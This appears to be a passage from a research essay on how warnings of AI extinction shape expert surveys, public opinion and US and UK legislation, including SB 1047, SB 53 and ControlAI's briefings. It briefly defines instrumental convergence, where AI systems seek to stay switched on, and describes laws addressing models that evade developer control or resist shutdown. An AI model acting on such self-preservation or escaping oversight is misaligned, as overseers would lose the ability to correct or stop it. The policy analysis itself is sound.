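Field tested familiarity with several terms from that research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. In the sample, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Another was "scalable oversight", which covers ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew "scalable oversight" well or fairly well agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

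Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. But concern may also lead to familiarity, since people who fear AI have more reason to study its dangers and to look for jobs in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. There were only about ten of them, but the sample was so small that they could account for a good part of the link between knowledge and concern. That link was weak in any case, as familiarity with instrumental convergence explained only about 5% of the variation in whether respondents considered catastrophic risks overstated.

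Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of three warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, or a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Their opinions changed little, and the differences between the groups were too small to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings might have had more effect. But reading one short text is not the same as knowing the research, and only 87 people reached the questions that followed.

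In the much larger 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines also gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment (9%) than those who had thought little about them (5%). Grace and colleagues say they cannot tell whether thinking about the subject improves people's predictions or worried people think about it more. Still, researchers who had thought little about it did not dismiss the risk, so ignorance cannot be enough to make people sceptical. Ignorance is not necessary for scepticism either, since sceptics such as LeCun have argued with the other side for years.

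### Experts expect more good and more harm

AI experts are generally far more optimistic about AI than the public. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares a survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 with one of AI experts. According to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. eWeek reports that 51% of the public and 15% of the 1,013 experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But both groups doubted that regulation would go far enough.

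On some measures, however, experts expect more harm than the public does. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the public put the chance at 35% and the experts at 62%. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, put it at 70%. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Luye Bao and colleagues in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Many experts evidently expect both larger harms and larger benefits than the public does, while much of the public doubts the benefits. In Britain, 36% of the public saw no way AI could improve people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed. Yet both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation,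 the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

Extinction may be an exception to this pattern. In 2026, 27% of American voters told *The Argument* that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only one researcher in ten in the 2023 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more, and many people would not call even 25% "likely". The surveys used different questions in different years, but the gap is wide. It was wider still at the Harvard talk, where Kestin and Soares adapted their main question from the 2023 survey. Before the talk, the audience's median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. Telling such people what most researchers think might well reassure them.

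### When people learn that experts agree

In 2015 the psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues proposed the gateway belief model to explain how public opinion responds to expert consensus. They developed it for climate change, where most Americans underestimated how many scientists agreed. The model begins with a consensus message, which tells people what share of experts accept a claim. For climate change, the message is that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate. People who read this raise their estimate of how many scientists agree. According to the model, they then become more convinced that the claim is true and more worried about the problem, and both increase their support for public action.

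The first step is well established. In the original experiment, with about 1,100 Americans, the message raised the average estimate of scientific agreement by roughly 13 percentage points. The later steps are more controversial. Dan Kahan reanalysed the data in 2017 and found that people who had seen the message were not significantly more convinced or more supportive of action than people who had not. He argued that van der Linden and his colleagues had inferred the later steps from correlations between people's answers.

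Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested the message on 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, which would put the average reader above about 68% of the comparison group. Personal beliefs about climate change rose by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and even the larger increase would put the average reader above only about 54% of the comparison group. Worry rose by about 0.05 standard deviations, too little to be sure the increase was real, and support for public action did not clearly increase.

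Some participants read a longer message, which added that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. It worked no better than the short one. Predictions of human extinction from AI are more like this addition than like the short message, because they are also about how bad things could get.

Climate messages also have the advantage of pushing nearly everyone in the same direction, because hardly anyone starts out believing that more than 97% of climate scientists agree. But if people learned that the median AI researcher gave extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance, those who had thought it impossible should become more worried, and those who had thought it likely should become less worried. The average might stay the same even if everyone believed the message. A statement that 70% of researchers want more safety research should have more consistent effects, but it would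 mainly build support for research funding, which few people oppose.

### When people see experts disagree

Studies of other subjects suggest that visible disagreement can weaken support for regulation. In a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans, published in 2014, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even a small minority of dissenting scientists reduced support for environmental policy. This result can be reconciled with Viscusi's finding that people give more weight to the more alarming of two accounts, because his participants were judging how dangerous something was. A person can find a disputed hazard frightening and still want scientists to settle the matter before the government acts.

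There is little direct evidence on AI. In YouGov's 2023 experiment on a six-month pause, adding the critics' views to the question made almost no difference to support, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. *How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* does deal with AI, but it is about support for AI research, not for restrictions. Hoes and Gilardi, like Roniger, varied the warning that people read, not the share of experts who endorsed it. None of these experiments shows whether learning how AI researchers divide over extinction would change anyone's support for a law.

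The way people hear about a disagreement can affect how large they think it is. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed participants how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. Participants who also read a comment from one economist on each side saw less difference between claims that nearly all the economists accepted and claims that divided them, even though they had the exact numbers. Legislative hearings often present experts in a similar way. If a committee invited Bengio to warn about extinction and LeCun to dismiss the risk, its members would learn that two eminent scientists disagree, but they could easily miss that most researchers want more work on safety.

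## What studies of lawmakers show

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, two political scientists tested ways of getting legislators interested in AI. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, and *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the results.

### A story, a fact sheet or neither

Schiff and Schiff wrote six versions of the email and assigned them at random. Some told a story about AI, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control version only described the think tank. The emails presented AI either as an ethical matter or as a contest for technological leadership, and invited legislators to a webinar. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar sign-ups and webinar attendance.

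Compared with the control email, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. Emails that stressed ethics did as well as those that stressed competition among legislators of both parties.

Both figures are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many offices respond to a plain email. The table shows their effect at three possible starting rates.

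| Offices per 1,000 that engage after a plain email | After expert information | After a story |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26 | 27 |
| 50 | 64 | 67 |
| 100 | 128 | 134 |

State legislators ignore most such approaches. That December, the same researchers invited 7,355 of them to fill in a survey about AI, and 129 (under 2%) did. The emails may have had a higher response rate, since clicking a link takes less effort than filling in a survey. But even at the highest rate in the table, about 87% of offices would have ignored an email with a story in it.

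Schiff and Schiff measured clicks and webinar sign-ups, not votes, and the stories they used were not about extinction. The two examples they give are about growing competition between the United States and China and the arrest of Robert Williams, whom facial recognition software had wrongly identified. A story about human extinction might get more attention because it is more dramatic, or less because staff think the sender is a crank.

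Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged much more than others, and so did offices in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. The second finding suggests that outsiders have most influence when a subject is new. By 2026 many more legislators had dealt with AI bills, so the same emails might achieve less.

### Congress and the public on Twitter

Legislators also hear about AI from the public. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 with the 1,477 that members of Congress sent. When public tweeting in a week was one standard deviation higher, Congress tweeted 22% more about AI, or about one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress. Congress had much less influence on public tweeting, at about 2%.

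Schiff also sorted the tweets by how they framed AI. Congress followed the public when people discussed AI as a source of innovation and economic growth. The link was weaker, and could have been due to chance, when people discussed ethics, which included bias, human rights and safety. There was almost no link when people discussed competition with other countries.

Yet the share of Congress's tweets on AI that mentioned ethics rose from almost zero to about half in those three years. Among the public, that share rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Members of Congress probably picked up their ethical concerns from academics, campaigners and journalists rather than from the public. If so, experts can put a danger on the political agenda without first persuading voters, as some of the research on low-priority issues suggests.

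Schiff warns that these links don't prove causation, because the same event could prompt both the public and Congress to tweet. People who use the hashtag #AI also differ from the average voter, and many are enthusiasts. Schiff did not include extinction among the frames he studied.

### How AI becomes a party issue

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports on a survey that 129 legislators completed, mostly in late 2021 and early 2022. In it, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Among Democrats, 76% called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, as did 70% of Republicans.

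Democrats and Republicans disagreed about remedies. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support building the government's own expertise in AI. Asked about police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

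The sample included only about 43 Democrats, and nobody from California or Texas took part. People who volunteer for a survey on AI policy are also likely to care more about it than their colleagues. Jacobson and colleagues therefore also looked at what legislators did, using records of hearings and votes on early state laws.

| State and year | What the law did | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened software used in decisions about pretrial release to public inspection | Unanimous |
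| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews, and get their consent | Both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Made some employers that use AI in hiring report applicants' race | Most legislators, with a small group of Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing systems for discrimination | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022 | Restricted facial recognition by police and schools | Democrats and some Republicans |

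The Idaho bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents denied that the software was racially biased, and the Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, changed his argument. Despite their disagreement about race, legislators could agree that nobody should lose their liberty because of a secret formula. Bail insurance companies, which stood to lose business if software led courts to release more people without bail, also helped the bill.

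In Colorado, ten insurance associations opposed the 2021 insurance bill and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. A year later, six academics spoke or wrote in favour of a bill to restrict facial recognition, and the only two opponents who testified came from the security industry. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill.

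Jacobson and colleagues conclude that four things can turn a new technology into a party issue: how people define the problem, what remedy they propose, who speaks for it, and which older policy area they attach it to. On this account, extinction is in some ways less likely to become a party issue, because neither party is identified with it and well-known academics deliver the warning. But campaigners want licences, enforceable limits or an outright ban, and these kinds of remedy divide the parties, so legislators who agree about the danger could still split over the bill.

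Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so these cases give no evidence about bills that failed. The cases also come from a time when AI companies had hardly begun to lobby state legislatures. Jacobson and colleagues expect cooperation to become harder as that lobbying improves and vague risks turn into specific ones.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected county, city and township officials in the United States. The first covered 524 officials in spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT that November, and the second covered 504 in May and June 2023.

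| Local officials' views | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI, all officials | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The gap between the parties on regulation fell from 32 points to 16 in a year. This is consistent with the evidence from the state legislatures, because agreeing that government should regulate AI is easier than agreeing on how. When Hatz and colleagues asked about particular policies, Democrats supported most of them more than Republicans did, although the two parties had similar expectations of AI's effects.

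It is unclear whether extinction warnings caused the darker outlook for 2100. The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement while the second survey was under way, and the open letter calling for a pause had appeared two months earlier. But officials had also had six months to try ChatGPT, and the harms they expected by 2050 were mostly familiar ones, with 83% predicting more surveillance and 69% more misinformation.

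Of the officials, 52% did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, while 30% did. Most thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years. Officials in this position have little reason to study AI themselves, so the people they listen to matter a great deal.

### Whether politicians learn from experts

In a national survey experiment published in 2022, Nathan Lee showed state and local policymakers established research findings on three policy debates. Some findings were more welcome to Democrats and others to Republicans. Officials of both parties shifted their views towards the evidence, even when it challenged their party's usual position.

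Danish local politicians did worse in experiments that Martin Baekgaard and colleagues published in 2019. They misread simple performance figures that conflicted with their views on public and private services, and more evidence made them rely on those views more. This difference may be partly due to the task, since Lee told officials what researchers had concluded, while the Danes had to interpret numbers themselves. If that is right, a legislator should learn more from a plain statement of what AI experts agree on than from a table of forecasts. However, experts do not agree on the probability of extinction.

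*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) measured legislators' actions after a briefing rather than their survey answers. Zelizer worked for a caucus on veterans' affairs in a Southern state legislature. He prepared neutral briefings on 16 real bills, randomly assigned four bills to each of 76 legislators, and briefed nearly all the legislators in person. They cosponsored 13.5% of the bills assigned to them and 8.1% of the others, or about one extra cosponsor for every 19 bills explained.

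One of the bills contained a serious drafting error, which Zelizer's briefing criticised. The sponsor corrected it before the vote, and 93% of the legislators who had not been briefed voted in favour. Support was 17 percentage points lower among those who had been briefed. That group had only about 19 legislators, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that a briefing can do more than make legislators favour whatever it covers.

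Zelizer also found that legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed became more likely to support the same bills. This indirect effect was nearly 80% as large as the direct effect of a briefing. It appeared only for bills that reached the floor, perhaps because legislators don't ask colleagues for advice until they have to vote. In another experiment, first-term members of both parties discussed randomly chosen bills as a group. Support for those bills rose, most among legislators who were not in the sponsor's party.

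These findings come from one legislature, and most of the bills were uncontroversial because few politicians want to oppose veterans. Even so, the briefings mainly persuaded legislators who were already inclined to agree. A briefing on extinction from AI would have to compete with hostile lobbyists and with experts who reject the premise, and a legislator who endorsed its conclusions would take a larger political risk.

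### What politicians think their voters want

Politicians who want to follow public opinion often misjudge it. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 American state politicians in 2012 and 2014, asking what share of their constituents supported various policies. In their 2018 article they compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion in each district. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative positions, and Republicans did so more than Democrats. Jean-Benoit Pilet, Lior Sheffer and colleagues later found the same tendency among most of the 866 politicians they interviewed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland.

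Correcting such mistakes can change votes. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson sent randomly chosen members of New Mexico's House of Representatives poll results from their own districts on a spending proposal. These members then voted more in line with local opinion than colleagues who did not get the results.

None of these researchers asked about AI. If American legislators make the same mistake about AI, they will underestimate how many of their voters want it regulated. In early 2026, three-quarters of the public did. It is less clear whether legislators would overestimate or underestimate voters' fear of extinction from AI, because that fear has no long association with either the left or the right.

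Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians misjudge public opinion partly because of who contacts them. In the years they studied, Republican citizens were especially likely to write to their legislators. Organised letter-writing about AI could have a similar effect. A legislator who gets fifty emails about superintelligence and none about deepfakes could easily conclude that voters care more about extinction than about deepfakes, when polls show the opposite.

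### Briefing lawmakers on extinction

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, warns lawmakers in person that AI could cause human extinction. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings in the UK between September 2024 and February 2026. All but 14 were with parliamentarians themselves. The campaign started with no contacts in Parliament. It asks every politician it meets to support a public statement.

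Support for the statement has grown quickly. In spring 2025, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reported that one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met supported it. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza) reports that by 5 May 2026 it had 125 supporters, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 48.5% of politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting later did. The Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the two houses, so about 7% of MPs had signed. ControlAI lists a former minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, among its backers.

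More than a hundred politicians have signed ControlAI's statement, which contains the word "extinction". When ControlAI first showed it to MPs and their staff, they predicted that no politician would sign a text with that word in it.

But the numbers don't measure how many politicians the briefings persuaded, and ControlAI has no comparison group of politicians it did not brief. Those who accept a meeting about AI risk are likely to be more worried or curious about it than those who ignore the invitation. Some would have signed if ControlAI had only sent them the text, and some did sign without a meeting. Others may have changed their minds because of the news. García Martínez acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development also made parliamentarians more receptive.

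lgonza compares the campaign with eight others instead, among them Zero Hour, which won the support of 246 parliamentarians for a climate and nature bill in about five and a half years. ControlAI recruited faster than most of them, with about three full-time staff working on Parliament. lgonza openly declares a conflict of interest, as a member of a group that some ControlAI staff founded. The comparison also mixes very different requests, from a signature on a parliamentary motion to a pledge on Palestine during the war in Gaza. Even a perfectly matched set of campaigns would show only how fast ControlAI collects names, and not how many of those names it would have had anyway.

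Because ControlAI cannot meet every politician at once, it could find out at little cost by approaching them in random order and, after six months, comparing those it had approached with those still waiting. It could count speeches and parliamentary questions as well as signatures. Zelizer's results suggest that briefed politicians would talk to colleagues on the waiting list, which would make the comparison understate the effect. García Martínez reports that this kind of spread became important once the campaign had 40 or 50 supporters, who began introducing ControlAI to other parliamentarians. Some of the growth in support could be an informational cascade.

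A signature also doesn't clearly show what a politician believes. The statement says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so politicians can sign without saying themselves that AI might cause extinction. It adds that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation that the UK government had already promised. A Labour MP could sign mainly to hold ministers to that promise. The statement doesn't mention a ban on superintelligence, although some supporters have since called for one.

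Emails from the public seem to have won few supporters. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these produced five to ten supporters, or at most one per thousand emails. In meetings, politicians can also object. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", which fits Witte's model. ControlAI now brings up possible next steps earlier in the conversation. García Martínez noticed little difference between the parties in these meetings and found that a politician's background mattered more.

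ControlAI has taken the same approach to other countries. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, reports that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, along with more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. Andrea also credits the campaign with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. ControlAI staff testified at them, but a committee might have taken up AI that year without prompting.

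In Britain, ControlAI's campaign has mostly reached politicians who do not set government policy. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that by July 2026 Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who sits in the House of Lords, was a prominent advocate for the campaign. Another supporter, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, has introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI drafted, but private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

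## What legislatures did with worst-case predictions, 2023 to mid-2026

Lawmakers who want to do more than sign a statement about extinction have to draft definitions, answer opponents and find votes, which leaves a paper trail. Political scientists study such records with a method called process tracing. They reconstruct a decision step by step and look for the evidence they would expect under each possible explanation. If fear of extinction helped to pass a bill, for example, somebody must have raised it with legislators before they voted. Finding it in their committee papers would leave that explanation possible but not confirm it, since those papers usually give other reasons too. A rule that makes little sense unless AI could escape human control would be stronger evidence.

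Process tracing cannot show how a legislature would have voted if nobody had mentioned extinction, or how much such warnings matter on average. Politicians also give public reasons they expect people to accept, so a veto message is better evidence of how a governor wanted to appear than of why he acted. Researchers also tend to choose famous bills, while most bills fail without anyone explaining why.

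### SB 1047 and the word "extinction"

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, roughly ten times the computing used for any model of the time, and cost over $100 million in computing. One of its three sponsoring organisations was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an affiliate of the group that published the one-sentence extinction statement.

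Legislators heard about the risk of extinction from their own staff. In June 2024 the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened their analysis of the bill with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, which warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The staff repeated the phrase when they called the amended bill a strong framework for oversight. They also reprinted the one-sentence statement and reminded members that the legislature had endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. AI researchers and others had agreed on these principles at a 2017 conference, and one principle describes the risks of AI as potentially catastrophic or existential.

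The bill's supporters used milder language in the same document. Wiener wrote about medicine, wildfire forecasting and the lessons of earlier technologies that nobody had controlled in time. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund warned that inaction could endanger Californians and national security. Neither mentioned extinction, perhaps because they expected legislators to find it far-fetched.

Both houses passed the bill at the end of August. The final text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), gave "critical harm" four meanings:

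- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Extinction would meet this definition, but so would a cyberattack that killed nobody, so a legislator could support the bill without believing that AI might end humanity. Fear of losing control is clearest in the item about models acting with little oversight and in the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, even during training. Someone worried only about criminals misusing a finished product would have little reason to require a way to stop its training, so this requirement is the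 best evidence that worst-case predictions shaped the text.

Developers would also have had to write and publish a safety plan, test each model before release, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the state could have fined them up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model the bill covered, the maximum fines would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

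Legislators had already softened the bill by then. In June it required a developer's safety plan to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. By August it required the developer only to take "reasonable care", and executives no longer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

### Experts and Democrats on both sides

Two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award supported the bill, and the third opposed it. In August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They considered the risks "probable and significant enough" to require safety testing, and thought some catastrophic risks could emerge within years. They gave no percentage and, like Wiener, did not mention extinction. They also argued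 that if the dangers were science fiction, companies should not mind being held responsible for preventing them. But companies would have had to pay for audits and tests even if no catastrophe was possible, which weakens this argument.

LeCun opposed the bill, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work helped start the present era of AI. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) objected that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee, discourage them from sharing models that universities depend on, and do nothing about bias and deepfakes. She did not claim that catastrophe was impossible. Her start-up had received money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that set up a website urging citizens to write to the legislature against the bill, according to TIME.

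Li also feared that a "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI, in which developers publish models for anyone to download and change. The Assembly committee had addressed this in June by limiting the shutdown requirement to models that a developer still controlled. Her objection about liability was harder to answer, because a developer who published a model could still have been liable if the model materially helped someone cause a critical harm.

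The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that OpenAI and Google nevertheless opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic cautiously supported it. The statement had required nothing of them, whereas the bill would have exposed them to audits and fines. Opinion on the bill did not follow party or ideological lines. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists Hollywood unions and Elon Musk among the supporters, and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former Speaker of the House, among the opponents.

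Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to Fortune (2024). Eight other California Democrats in Congress asked the governor to veto it. The most detailed criticism came from one of them, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. In a letter to Wiener that the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she complained that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. She also pointed out that nobody had developed standard tests for whether a model could cause a critical harm.

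After the legislature amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still opposed it. They preferred to prevent AI-assisted weapons through federal controls on the physical equipment needed to make them. They cited testimony to their committee by Emily Bender, one of the academics behind the distraction hypothesis. Industry groups were blunter. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* (2024) quotes one of its policy directors comparing the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*.

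By August, the bill's opponents were the ones bringing up existential risk. They could persuade legislators who were unsure about extinction that the bill was premature, costly or aimed at the wrong problem, without having to show that the danger was unreal.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and said that California might have to act without Congress.

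He objected to the bill's method and wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science". The bill singled out models by size and cost, but he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on large models even when people used them for basic tasks. The first objection was a reason to write a broader law and the second a reason to write a narrower one, a tension Wiener noticed. In his response, published by the California State Senate, Wiener added that companies developing extremely powerful AI still faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

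Newsom did not mention extinction. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous month to deal with "specific, known risks" from AI. The legislature had sent him bills on deepfakes, misinformation and privacy in the same session that it debated catastrophe. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms in a legislature. It counts against the idea, although nobody knows how many more such bills would have passed without SB 1047.

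The message fits at least two explanations. Newsom may have wanted better evidence before regulating, or he may have wanted to avoid a fight with an industry important to his state. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes SB 1047 as Silicon Valley lobbyists' top target that session. Fortune reported that after the veto, Newsom asked Li, one of the bill's best-known critics, to lead a group of researchers proposing new safeguards.

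### The law that survived

Li's group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". According to the California State Senate, Wiener presented it as a way to write into law promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. OpenAI and business groups still opposed it and asked for national rules, while Anthropic supported it. The campaign group Encode said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

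The state Senate voted 37–0 for the bill, according to a later analysis by the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Senators cast those votes in the spring, on a version that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. Lofgren and Eshoo had liked both provisions when they were in SB 1047. Wiener didn't add the rules on catastrophic risk until July, so a reader could easily overestimate the agreement behind the final bill from the Senate's vote.

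New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The original text prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing the bill that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) compares the main duties in the two laws. The table compares their final versions with SB 1047.

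| Requirement | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Yes | No | No |
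| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training computation | $1 million | $1 million |

Legislators kept the duties to disclose information and dropped those that could have stopped a release, but they remained at least as willing to describe the danger. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of damage. A draft that summer had set the casualty threshold at 100 people. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the definition includes such harm when a model causes it by evading the control of its developer or user. SB 1047 had referred only to models acting with limited oversight. California law therefore now names the loss of control that Hinton and Bengio warn about. It requires a company to publish its plans for managing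 that risk, but does not forbid the company to release a model that poses it.

The removal of the audits is a clue to why the duties shrank. In July 2025 SB 53 still required audits from 2030, to give a new auditing industry time to grow, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law left them out. Li's group had recommended third-party evaluations as a way to make companies more transparent, so a lack of expert support is not an obvious reason for dropping the audits. Cost and industry resistance are more likely explanations, although no public document proves this.

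New York left audits out of the RAISE Act for a tactical reason. Alex Bores, its Assembly sponsor, told Axios in *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* that he and his co-sponsor thought the audit section had become too weak. Legislators in other states feared that lobbyists would treat a weak version as the most any state could demand, so the sponsors saved audits for another bill.

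Illinois then restored the audit requirement with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to make large frontier developers undergo annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028, two years later than under SB 1047. That bill had failed in California, the state with the most AI companies. Illinois has far fewer, and it acted after two states had already accepted safety plans and incident reports. This sequence fits Kingdon's account of ready-made proposals better than it fits a sudden response to alarm.

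### Ninety-nine to one

Congress nearly blocked all these laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The ban would have covered California's laws on catastrophic risk and hundreds of others on deepfakes, hiring and children's safety. More than 30 California legislators from both parties wrote to congressional leaders to object. The California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025) summarised their objection that the ban threatened public safety and state sovereignty.

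In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort to keep the moratorium, and fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee became the decisive opponent. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. Blackburn agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions for laws on child safety and people's likenesses. She withdrew her support a day later, saying the text could still let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Seventeen Republican governors had objected that Congress was taking away their states' powers. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

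The vote makes senators' opposition to the moratorium look stronger than it was. Once Blackburn had changed sides, the moratorium was likely to lose, and its supporters had nothing to gain by defending it on the record. Even Cruz voted to strike it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

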